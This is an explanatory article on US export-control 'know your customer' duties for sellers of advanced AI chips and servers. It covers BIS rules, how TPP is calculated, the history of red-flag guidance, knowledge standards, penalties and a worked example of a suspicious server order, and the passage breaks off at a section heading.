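# Know-Your-Customer Duties for Sellers of High-Performance Computing Hardware

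## What does "know your customer" mean in export law, and which hardware does it concern?

"Know your customer" usually refers to the checks a business makes on the people it deals with. In United States export law, it has a narrower meaning: a seller of sensitive goods must watch for signs that a buyer will misuse them or pass them to someone the government wants to keep them from, and must ask questions when it sees such signs. This applies to many kinds of goods, but it is now especially important for the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful of these processors to China since October 2022, and an obvious way around the restriction is diversion, which means moving goods to a place, user or use other than the one the buyer declared.

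The rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

### What an export license is, and when a seller needs one

An export license is the government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The seller applies, describing the goods and the buyer, and BIS grants or refuses the license. BIS also announces in advance how it will review applications. In January 2026, for instance, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a "presumption of denial", under which an applicant should expect a refusal, to case-by-case review.

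Many goods need no export license. To find out whether a sale needs one, a seller works through the questions in BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, including what the item is and where it is going. The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive goods into numbered entries, and anything without its own entry falls into a residual class, EAR99, which covers many consumer and industrial products. Each entry gives a reason for control, and an official chart shows whether that reason calls for a license in the destination country. These rules are called item-based controls, and a seller can usually apply them with a datasheet and a shipping address.

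The seller then has to consider the end user and the end use, meaning who will finally receive the goods and what they will use them for. Even if the item and the country don't require a license, one may be necessary because of what the seller knows about the buyer. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that a fact is highly probable. A laboratory pump that needs no license for one customer can need one for another if the seller knows that the second customer is making chemical weapons. Lawyers call this a catch-all control because it covers goods that are not on a control list.

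BIS also keeps several lists of named parties, of which the Entity List is the best known. In most cases, a company on that list cannot receive anything subject to the EAR without a license. *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025), a legal commentary on Mondaq, notes that these lists apply under strict liability. A seller who ships to a listed company without a required license has broken the rule even if it didn't know the company was listed, and its knowledge affects only the penalty.

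For AI chips, whether a sale needs a license depends on the buyer as well as the chip. A license requirement applies to sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, wherever the company takes delivery. Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 countries by the count in the National Law Review (2026), including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement can therefore cover a Singapore firm with a parent in Shenzhen. The shipping address will not reveal the parent, so someone has to look into who owns the buyer.

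### Export, reexport and transfer

The EAR apply to three kinds of movement. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer (in-country) as "a change in end use or end user" within the same foreign country.

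When a California company ships a server to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor sends it on to a data center in Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the data center's owner later sells it to another firm in Malaysia, that is a transfer. Each step can need its own license, because an American item stays subject to the EAR after each resale.

The definition of a transfer includes a change of use, so a machine can be transferred while staying in the same rack under the same owner. BIS relied on this definition in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule it issued in November 2026. If a foreign data center lawfully installs controlled chips and later begins renting large amounts of their computing power to restricted-country companies, it needs a license from that point.

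The EAR also cover some chips made outside the United States. Nvidia, the American company that designs the best-known AI chips, does not manufacture them. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Datasheet* lists the H100 processor as made with a process run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so an H100 could be shipped from Taiwan to a customer in Europe without entering the United States. The EAR still apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and to goods that are the "direct product" of certain American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that an item with no American parts can meet the second test because it was made on equipment designed in the United States. Advanced AI chips depend on American design work, software or machinery nearly everywhere they are made, so American law applies to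 them nearly everywhere.

### How this differs from a bank's duty

The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes it as a standard that the banking sector developed to identify clients and verify who they are. In outline, a bank does this for every client before it opens an account, even if nothing looks wrong. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to the authorities.

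Traditionally, an exporter's duty to inquire has begun only when something looks wrong. In its standing guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS asks sellers to look out for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. One example is a customer who offers cash for a very expensive machine when the terms of sale call for financing. A seller who finds a red flag has to inquire, but if there are none and no other part of the EAR expressly requires a check, BIS recognizes "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify" or otherwise check what the customer has told them.

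An exporter's know-your-customer duty is much lighter than a bank's. A bank must gather new information about its customers, whereas an exporter need only consider what it happens to receive in the normal course of business. BIS does forbid sellers to cut that information off, a practice it calls self-blinding. Still, a front company with a plausible website, an ordinary-sized order and a good story may raise no red flag, and the seller can then lawfully take the story at face value.

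The lighter duty has some merit, because exporters sell an enormous range of mostly harmless goods, and keeping a bank-style file on everyone who buys a pump would cost a lot and catch few violations. The case is weaker for a small class of very expensive machines that matter to national security, and for these BIS has moved some way toward the banking model. Under the November 2026 rule, chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners, as part of complying with the new controls.

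### Who can ask questions along the chain

A seller can only notice what happens in its own dealings, so it matters how many parties handle a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the sales channels for Nvidia's chips. The table adds the manufacturing steps before those sales and the renting of chips afterward.

| Link | Who does it | What it is in a position to learn |
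|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Which server makers, distributors and large customers buy from it |
| Foundry, which makes the chip | TSMC | Who the designer is, and roughly how powerful the chip will be |
| Packager, which assembles and tests the finished part | Specialist firms, or the foundry itself | What goes into the package, including any high-bandwidth memory |
| Server maker | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE | Who wants the machines, in what configuration, and who asks for repairs |
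| Distributor | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics | Which reseller is buying, but rarely the end customer |
| Reseller | Many small firms around the world | Who the end customer is and what use it declares |
| Data center operator | Cloud companies and other hosts | Who rents the chips, and how much computing power each renter uses |
| Tenant | AI developers and other renters | What the chips are actually doing, and whether anyone else has access |

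Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker, so the designer or manufacturer deals with the final owner. It is harder to identify the final owner when chips pass through more sellers. Distributors seldom sell to end customers, so there may be a server maker, a distributor and a reseller between Nvidia and the final owner, each of which knows its immediate buyer and perhaps little more.

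Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a distributor or reseller later does with the chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The reseller is liable, even if it is a foreign firm. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign firm or bar it from receiving American exports, but a criminal case requires an indictment from the Justice Department and then an arrest or extradition. The reseller is the seller best placed to question the end customer, but it is often the hardest for American officials to reach.

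Sellers sometimes get a second chance to check a customer after the sale, when a server breaks or its owner wants an upgrade. BIS counts a request to service or upgrade an item as a red flag when the supplier has reason to doubt that the end user ever obtained a license the item required.

The first and last commercial relationships in the chain were slow to attract attention. At the start, a foundry deals with a designer who might be a cover for somebody else. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise by specified means. At the other end, a cloud customer never takes possession of a chip. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that American cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identity before giving them access to advanced AI computing. They thought this was a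 missed opportunity because the operator already meters usage for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, neither of which a company can do once it has shipped a chip.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Before any of these companies can decide how hard to look at a buyer, it has to know whether the chip is one of the controlled ones. BIS settles this mainly with a single number, total processing performance or TPP. The official definition appears in the text of control list entry 3A090, which BIS reissued in a correction to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

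TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, the step that AI models repeat vast numbers of times. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet is normally twice the MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. If it contains several processing units, their scores are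 added together.

Take the H100 in its fastest form, which Nvidia sells as the SXM version. NVIDIA gives its peak speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 teraFLOPS, that is, 1,979 trillion operations per second. There is a catch in that figure. An early copy of the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) carries a footnote explaining that it assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without it. So:

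- 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second
- 989.5 × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit figures give the same score, since 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 is also 15,832. A seller who forgot the footnote and didn't halve the speed would get 31,664. A seller who used the speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter more in scientific computing than in AI, would get 67 × 64 = 4,288, which is below the main threshold. The rule about taking the highest score prevents this second mistake. The model name alone is not enough to determine the score, because the slower PCIe version of the H100 scores 12,104, based on the 1,513 teraFLOPS on PNY's datasheet.

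The H100 is no longer near the top of the range. The National Law Review's table of approximate values lists Nvidia's newer B300 at 54,000 TPP. For groups of chips, the measure is "aggregate TPP", and the November 2026 rule on data centers sets a threshold of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

### The control list entries

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS created the controls on advanced chips and on computers that contain them. A follow-up with the same main title (2023) reorganized the controls into roughly their present form.

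Entry 3A090 covers the chips themselves. Paragraph .a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 SXM has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with advanced transistor designs. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,400, half the main threshold, and an area of 400 square millimeters would have a density of 6 and fall under paragraph .a. Without this second test, a designer could stay below 4,800 by making smaller chips, and a buyer could order more of them to compensate. Paragraph .b covers a band of less powerful chips, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

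Entry 4A090 covers computers and other assemblies that contain chips meeting the 3A090 limits. BIS also added paragraphs ending in .z to nine other entries, for equipment that was already listed there for another reason, such as its encryption functions. A server's classification depends on the chip inside it, so a company that buys H100s and sells finished servers must answer the same classification question as Nvidia.

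Paragraphs .a and .b do not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. A computer that contains only such chips is also outside 4A090.

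## What did US rules expect exporters to know before 1993?

Sellers can classify a chip by its performance mostly by reading its datasheet, and until 1991 American rules required little more than that for most kinds of goods. BIS's *Introduction to the EMS Guidelines*, a preface to its advice on in-house compliance programs, describes the old procedure. An exporter checked the item and the destination country against the Commerce Control List. If the list did not restrict that item for that country, the exporter could usually ship under a "general license", a standing permission in the regulations that required no application. Otherwise the exporter generally applied for a "validated license", and officials decided on that particular sale. The buyer's identity and plans mattered only in special cases, chiefly certain nuclear uses and people whom the government had barred from dealing in American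 exports.

Officials had therefore done most of the risk assessment before a seller met a customer. But the Commerce Department had also begun advising sellers on how to spot suspicious buyers, and this advice is the oldest part of today's know-your-customer guidance.

### The red flags of the mid-1980s

BIS dated its existing red flags and guidance to "the mid-1980s" in its 2004 proposal to update them, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*. No dated copy from the 1980s has been found, so it isn't clear exactly when the department first issued them.

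*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* (1996) lists twelve red flags. Some describe a buyer who doesn't know what the product can do but wants it anyway, or who turns down routine installation, training and maintenance. Many of the others concern shipping, such as vague delivery dates, a route that is odd for the product or destination, packaging that doesn't suit the stated destination, or a final recipient that turns out to be a freight forwarder (a company that moves other people's goods). The last is a buyer who becomes evasive when asked whether the goods are for domestic use, export or reexport.

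These are signs that goods are heading somewhere other than the address on the paperwork. That was a natural worry in the 1980s, when Western governments were trying to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, and it has no particular connection with nuclear or chemical weapons. The same list also appeared in the rules for special licenses, under the name "signs of potential diversion". *Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995), from the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, which became BIS in 2002), explains that a special license allowed many shipments without a government review of each one, so the company needed its own way of catching the bad ones.

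The guidance that accompanies the list, which tells sellers what to do about a red flag, appears to be newer than the list. BIS's *Know Your Customer Guidance*, an archived page from the agency's website, gives no date of first issue. It has the agency's present name, but it uses the terms "general license" and "validated license", which the department dropped in 1996. Its opening paragraph ties the advice to rules, most of them from 1991, under which an exporter needs a license if it "knows" that an otherwise exempt shipment is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them, in certain destinations. The page also refers to lists of red flags that Commerce "has developed", which suggests the lists already existed.

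The earliest firmly dated publication of the guidance is a Federal Register notice of December 23, 1993. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprints parts of it. Officials most likely drew up the red flags in the mid-1980s to catch diversion, then wrote the guidance around them after 1991 to explain what "knows" meant. BIS's 2004 remark does not distinguish the red flags from the guidance, but it could still be right about both if an earlier version of the guidance existed, perhaps for the nuclear rules, which already considered end use before 1991.

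### What "knows" and "is informed" meant

The 1991 rules came out of the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, the first Bush administration's program against the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. At the time, controls on trade with the former Soviet bloc were easing and, according to BIS, events in the Middle East had drawn attention to weapons programs there. The new rules were catch-all controls, so a shipment could now need a validated license even if the item and destination did not otherwise require one.

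An exporter had to apply for a license if it "knew" that the goods were for one of these weapons programs, or if it "was informed" of this by the government. Suppose a company sells ordinary temperature controllers, which are on no control list, to a trading firm abroad. Before 1991 a general license would have covered the sale. Under the new rules, the company needed a validated license if one of its engineers learned that the controllers were going to a missile plant. If nobody at the company knew this but American intelligence had traced the trading firm to the plant, officials could inform the company, which would then need a license too.

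The test was stricter for nuclear programs. The exporter needed a license if it knew or had "reason to know" of the forbidden use, so a company that had the relevant facts could not excuse itself by failing to draw the conclusion.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, these rules applied to almost any item that an exporter knew might be used in any way in a chemical, biological or missile program. Commerce narrowed them in December 1993 by requiring that the item be "directly employed" in the program. The Office remarked that sellers of toilet paper and light bulbs would then have nothing to worry about. Germany and Japan were the only other countries with a knowledge test that applied to any kind of product.

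The knowledge test moved part of the government's work to the seller. With a control list, officials decide in advance which goods and countries are dangerous, and they review license applications for sales that need further judgment. But officials may never see a sale covered only by a knowledge test unless the seller recognizes a problem and applies. The seller has to connect what a customer told a salesperson with what the goods could do, and it faces a penalty if it ignores the connection. The "is informed" test leaves the investigation to the government, but it is useful only when officials already have a shipment or customer to warn about.

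The end of the Cold War probably magnified this change. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that Commerce had been handling 100,000 to 125,000 license applications a year, and that relaxed controls on trade with former adversaries cut this to about 24,000 in 1992. Many sales that officials would once have examined now went ahead without government review. If the goods were going to a weapons program, the seller was often the only party able to notice before they left. In September 1992 BXA published its first guidelines for company compliance programs, which included ways to screen both customers and goods.

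### Supercomputers: conditions on the buyer

For supercomputers, the government wanted much more than an alert seller. These machines were useful in designing nuclear weapons and in anti-submarine warfare, and by the mid-1980s American officials worried about who used them as well as who owned them. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of papers that were secret until 2012, shows how an interagency committee approached the problem.

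In March 1984 these officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. They thought it futile to keep the machines out of the Soviet bloc if Soviet scientists could run their programs on one elsewhere. Japan agreed, and from then on both countries' export sales included the clause "no access for COCOM proscribed nationals". COCOM was the committee through which Western governments coordinated controls on technology for Communist countries, so the clause required the computer's owner to keep citizens of those countries from using it. It also covered Chinese citizens, although officials expected to reconsider this as relations with China improved. West Germany joined the arrangement, whose existence was classified.

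A seller could write such a clause into a contract, but keeping the promise was up to the customer. This was manageable because there were so few customers. The officials counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, excluding the Defense Department's, and only 44 of them were outside the United States.

The American machines were a weak point because the United States had no equivalent rule at home. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications to keep people away from its computers. Scientists from the proscribed countries had spent hundreds of hours on American ones, which some officials considered long enough for militarily valuable work. When the committee met on August 12, 1985, its options included barring these visitors altogether, mainly by refusing visas, and letting them work on approved projects while someone screened their programs. The argument for screening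 was that people would be unlikely to run military work if they thought someone was watching. The arguments against it were that it would be complicated, would leave decisions and enforcement to the managers of computer centers, and would be even harder for them to enforce on users who connected remotely.

The committee's working group also proposed that computer centers physically protect their machines and remote terminals, give every user a password, and set up separate categories of access. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for four new university centers, replied that there were too many remote terminals to protect. It suggested securing the front-end computers through which users reached the main machine. Two of the privately owned supercomputers were for hire to any customer, and the working group expected such commercial centers to know their customers less well than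 universities knew theirs. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 deals with much the same problem. The 1985 meeting did not settle the matter, and the committee asked for more consultation with universities, using the "no access" policy as its starting proposal.

Six years later the White House made a version of the arrangement public. President Bush's press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* that the United States and Japan had finished a new round of talks on June 6. A supercomputer now meant any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second. (Nvidia's datasheet lists an H100 at 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, about 340,000 times as many, though the two measures count operations somewhat differently.) Exports to many friendly countries would become simpler. Sales to countries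 that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would be subject to "strict safeguards against misuse", and the two governments would consult each other before each one.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*, the safeguards included constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of programs, audits of the computer's activity, and limits on who could use it and what types of program they could run. The Commerce Department later spelled out the conditions. The computer had to run software that admitted only authorized people, detected attempts to break in, limited usage and kept logs. Security staff had to arrange round-the-clock monitoring and, when necessary, inspect programs to see whether they conformed with the license.

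Under a plan like this, nobody had to rely on the buyer's word, because the logs and inspections could show what the buyer did after the sale. But each machine needed guards and auditors, which made sense for a few dozen very expensive computers and much less sense once computers of the same power became common. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Clinton administration agreed in September 1993 that it could no longer control computers at the previous performance levels.

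### Should the knowledge tests have gone?

Exporters of other goods had their own complaints about the 1991 rules, and in its 1994 study the Office of Technology Assessment considered whether to abolish the "knows, is informed, or has reason to know" tests.

At least before the December 1993 guidance, industry representatives argued that virtually every exporter would have to set up a costly program to find out what its customers were doing, which they saw as doing intelligence work for the government. They also thought much of the effort would be wasted, because a weapons program that could not buy an ordinary product from an American company would get it from a foreign one.

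Some of their objections were about fairness. Honest companies took on a legal risk, while criminal ones didn't apply for licenses. Many honest companies had never realized how broad the rule was and kept selling, which gave them an advantage over competitors who complied. And when officials warned one exporter about a bad customer, they did not always warn its rivals, who could then take the business. Commerce officials admitted this and said they would do better. The grievance is real, but it is a reason to warn more companies and gives little reason to drop the test.

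The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to replace the tests with a single published list of every product, country and end user that required a license, so that sellers could look up whether they needed one. The list might also have helped foreign governments with fewer intelligence resources. However, the association would have included only entries that the other significant supplier countries also agreed to enforce, which would have left the United States little room to act alone.

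The Office saw other difficulties with publishing everything. A suspect that finds its name on a list learns it is being watched and may work out how. A front company can change its name and address and start again. Some suspicions will be wrong, and the government may be unable to defend the correct ones without exposing a secret source. But the Office pointed out that a buyer often learns it is under suspicion anyway when the government refuses a license.

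Defenders of the tests emphasized that a supplier might see things the government could not. Their example was the calutron, an electromagnetic device that Iraq had built to enrich uranium. If a military research establishment in another country ordered parts that would suit a calutron, the supplier might guess their purpose even though the parts were on no control list. A knowledge test would require the supplier to apply for a license rather than fill the order without telling anyone, so the government would learn that a secret weapons program might exist.

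The best reason to have kept the tests seems to be that a supplier will sometimes be the first to have reason to suspect a customer. Officials can't list a customer, or inform an exporter about it, until they have some reason to suspect it themselves. The Office noted that American companies had already given the government important leads about illegitimate buyers, which is some evidence that suppliers did sometimes suspect a customer first.

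The defenders also denied that the burden was heavy. "Reason to know" had long been the standard for nuclear exports and in other areas of law, and courts had generally rejected unreasonable interpretations of it. The Office added that no company appeared to have been punished for failing to apply for a license when it allegedly knew that its goods would go to a banned project. That should have reassured nervous exporters, but it also meant that careless sellers had little to fear from the rule and little reason to change their behavior.

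The Office described two compromises. The government could have kept only the "is informed" test, which Germany was apparently willing to accept for the European Union's rules even though its own law went further. Officials could still have stopped sales they learned about through intelligence, but they could no longer have expected companies to report red flags. Alternatively, the government could have limited the knowledge test to a published list of products that were significantly useful to weapons programs. Companies in doubt about a buyer could have asked for an advisory opinion, and the government could have published its opinions to give other sellers the same warning. The extra duties that BIS now places on sellers of AI chips similarly apply to a short list of goods.

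### The 1996 regulations

Commerce kept the knowledge tests and reorganized the regulations around them as part of a larger simplification that began in 1993. BXA published a full draft in May 1995. The old regulations prohibited all exports unless a general or validated license covered them. The draft reversed this, requiring a license only where the regulations expressly said so. The term "general license" disappeared, and "license" came to mean only a permission that BXA issued on application.

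That change made it more important for sellers to find the requirements that did exist. BXA gathered those that depended on the end use or end user into Part 744 of the regulations. Separate sections covered nuclear activities, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for ships. Another section limited what Americans could personally do to help weapons programs, even if they exported nothing. The nuclear section kept both "know" and "reason to know."

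The final regulations, published on March 25, 1996, included the know-your-customer guidance and the twelve red flags. In May 1997 BXA amended the text and renumbered it as Supplement No. 3 to Part 732, its present place. Its legal status remained modest, and until at least 2004 the supplement included the statement that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR".

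## What must a seller do when it does not know the buyer's end use?

A seller usually has an order, a company name and a delivery address, but no way of its own to see what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS explains step by step what the seller should do with the information it has in its know-your-customer guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732.

### The steps in the guidance

A seller first decides whether the sale has any red flags. The list in BIS's supplement grew from 12 entries in 1996 to 29 by early 2026, mostly because BIS added entries about chips and chipmaking machines. Two entries have little effect at present because BIS has suspended entry 29, on ownership, and in November 2026 removed the control on AI models that entry 28 refers to, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The list is only illustrative, so a seller also has to notice oddities that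 aren't on it, which can take some knowledge of the trade. One of BIS's examples is an order for 120-volt equipment from a country with a 220-volt supply.

If there is no red flag, the seller can take the customer's word and repeat it in the export documents it files. If there is a red flag, the seller has "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances" and to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. The current guidance gives little idea of how thorough the inquiry must be. BIS was more specific in a revision proposed in 2004 and later abandoned. BIS would have expected an inquiry "reasonable for a party in your circumstances", and a more thorough one from a manufacturer filling a special order for an industry it knows well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf equipment. The revision suggested questioning the customer and the end user, searching public information,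 and consulting official sources where they exist.

Once the seller has the answers, it reviews everything it has learned and decides whether they explain the red flag. In an example from the 2004 draft, a buyer suddenly changes its delivery instructions, which seems suspicious until the seller establishes that a fire has damaged the original site. If the explanation holds, the sale can go ahead. If the seller still has reason for concern, BIS advises it either to drop the sale or to send BIS all the relevant information, for instance in a license application, and wait.

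BIS warns sellers not to self-blind, for example by telling salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect a company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company, so the company needs a process for salespeople to report doubts to a senior official who can judge them. BIS could regard the lack of such a process as another form of self-blinding.

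A company that has always asked few questions hasn't cut off any information, but it will see fewer red flags than a rival that interviews every buyer. For AI chips, BIS narrowed this gap in the rules in December 2024, when it made uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user a red flag in itself.

### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance in Part 772 of the EAR to include positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The words "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" all have this meaning, so the stricter wording of the 1991 nuclear rule no longer sets a separate standard.

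Because people rarely write down that they expect their goods to be diverted, the definition also lets BIS infer awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of facts they know or their "willful avoidance of facts". Suppose a European buyer mentions a warehouse in Shenzhen in an email to a sales manager at a server company. If the manager ships the order without asking about the warehouse, that is conscious disregard. If the manager instead asks the buyer to leave such details out of future emails, that is willful avoidance. In either case, it would not help the manager that nobody ever said the servers were going to China.

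The same wording has been in the main American law against bribing foreign officials since 1988 and in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog. Under the bribery law, it covers companies that pay an agent and deliberately avoid learning whom the agent pays.

The definition sets no numerical threshold for "high probability". Presumably a seller lacks knowledge if it sees a one-in-ten chance of diversion and has knowledge if it sees a nine-in-ten chance. Suspicious orders often fall between these two cases, where it is open to argument whether the seller has knowledge.

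### What binds the seller and what only advises it

BIS still says that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR", and its *Steps for Using the EAR* describes all of Part 732 as "suggested steps" for working out one's obligations. A seller who ignores a red flag on a sale that turns out to be harmless has generally broken no rule. The binding rules are in other parts of the EAR and include the license requirements, the definition of knowledge, the ban on misrepresenting material facts in export documents, and the duty to keep records.

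BIS's red-flag guidance closely follows the definition of knowledge. A seller that notices a red flag and ships without asking has disregarded a fact it knew, and a seller that self-blinds has willfully avoided learning one. If the goods' real end use required a license, BIS can cite the ignored red flag as evidence that the seller knew. A seller that goes ahead with an unexplained red flag runs, in BIS's words, "the risk of having had 'knowledge'". The guidance is useful because it tells sellers in advance how BIS is likely to judge them if something goes wrong.

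Ignoring the guidance can also make a penalty heavier. When BIS issued new red flags for AI chips in May 2025, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies to update their internal policies, because BIS could treat a failure to do so as an aggravating factor (*U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025).

BIS has tied its know-your-customer guidance to firmer duties in two recent rules. Red flag 29 gives a seller that knows listed parties own part of a foreign company "an affirmative duty" to determine how much they own. If the seller can't find out, it may need a license. This duty depends on BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on listed parties to companies that are at least 50% owned by them. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027. Under the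 remote access rule of November 2026, an exporter that ships advanced chips to a foreign data center without a license must tell the data center to follow the know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### Which violations require knowledge

Whether the seller's knowledge matters depends on the rule.

| What the seller does without a required license | Does the violation depend on knowledge? |
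|---|---|
| Ships a controlled item to a country for which that item needs a license | No |
| Ships to a company on the Entity List | No |
| Ships an otherwise exempt item for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or in missiles | Yes |
| Ships advanced chips to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted-country companies | Yes |

Section 764.2(e) also prohibits a person from dealing with an item when they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. This applies to those who had no part in the original violation, such as a repair company.

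Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation to about $374,000 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, the transaction value usually sets the limit. If a company sells 100 servers at an assumed price of $300,000 each, the sale is worth $30 million and the maximum penalty is $60 million. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could be worse than the fine for a manufacturer that sells worldwide.

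Criminal penalties require a willful violation, which generally means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. They can reach $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

### An order for 100 servers

Suppose a server maker in Texas gets an order from an unfamiliar reseller in Warsaw. The reseller wants 100 servers, each with eight H100 chips. It declines installation and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final destination.

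The seller checks the item and the country. Since November 2026, advanced chips have needed a license for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Poland is not among them, so the seller has to rely on its own judgment about the Warsaw order, at least if neither the reseller nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. If the reseller had been a local firm in Singapore, the seller would have had to apply for a license however honest the order looked, and BIS would have reviewed the sale.

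The seller then finds several red flags. The customer has little or no business background and has declined a routine service. A freight forwarder is the final destination, and the seller doesn't know who will own or use the machines. Some of these may have innocent explanations. Resellers often install equipment themselves, and a forwarder may only be holding the servers for customs. BIS's 2004 draft would not have counted a forwarder's address as a red flag if the shipping documents identified the end user. But a single red flag is enough to require an inquiry.

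The seller asks who the end customer is and contacts that customer directly. It also asks where the servers will run and checks whether the site could support them. Nvidia rates each H100 of this type at up to 700 watts, so the 800 chips alone could draw 560 kilowatts, more than a small office could supply. The order also comes to about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the data center rule, so if the chips are for hire, the seller needs to know who will rent them. *Know Your Customer Resources*, a set of training slides for exporters by Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz, recommends asking the customer for an end-use certification (a statement of what the goods are for) and keeping copies of all documents and communications. Those records may later be the seller's best evidence that it did not disregard anything.

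If the reseller names a Polish university, and the university confirms the purchase, shows the seller its machine room and explains that its own staff will install the servers, the seller can ship. If the reseller refuses to name an end user, the seller should decline the order or take it to BIS. If the seller shipped anyway and the servers turned up in China, BIS could cite the red flags that the seller saw but did not resolve.

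### An answer that nobody can check

Suppose the reseller replies that its customer is a new drug-discovery company that wants to keep its plans from competitors. The company exists but registered only four months ago. It signs an end-use certification but won't allow a visit, and it says the forwarder is storing the servers until the company's building is ready. All of this could be true, but the seller can confirm very little of it.

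The reply would explain the red flags if it were true. In the supplement, BIS asks only whether red flags "can be explained or justified", but the website version of its guidance adds that the explanation should give evidence of the customer's good faith and of the legitimacy of the sale. By that standard a plausible story is not enough, and the certification adds little, since someone willing to lie in an email would probably also sign a false statement.

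The legal position is less clear when the seller honestly believes there is a one-in-three chance that the servers will go to China. It is hard to call that awareness of a high probability. If the seller ships the servers and they do go to China, it might well defend itself successfully against a charge that depends on knowledge, even though it ignored BIS's advice not to proceed while it still had reason for concern.

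Sellers of AI chips would be unwise to rely on that defense. The December 2024 red flag on uncertain owners and users applies "in particular" to items where a seller would typically have the information, and BIS names advanced computing items as an example. Sellers of such expensive machines usually know a good deal about where they are going, so not knowing is itself suspicious. The seller should treat the red flag as unresolved and apply for a license. An honest start-up would then have to wait, or might lose out to a competitor with a more trusting supplier. That is a real drawback, but BIS can consult intelligence that a server maker doesn't have.

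### An honest buyer who later resells

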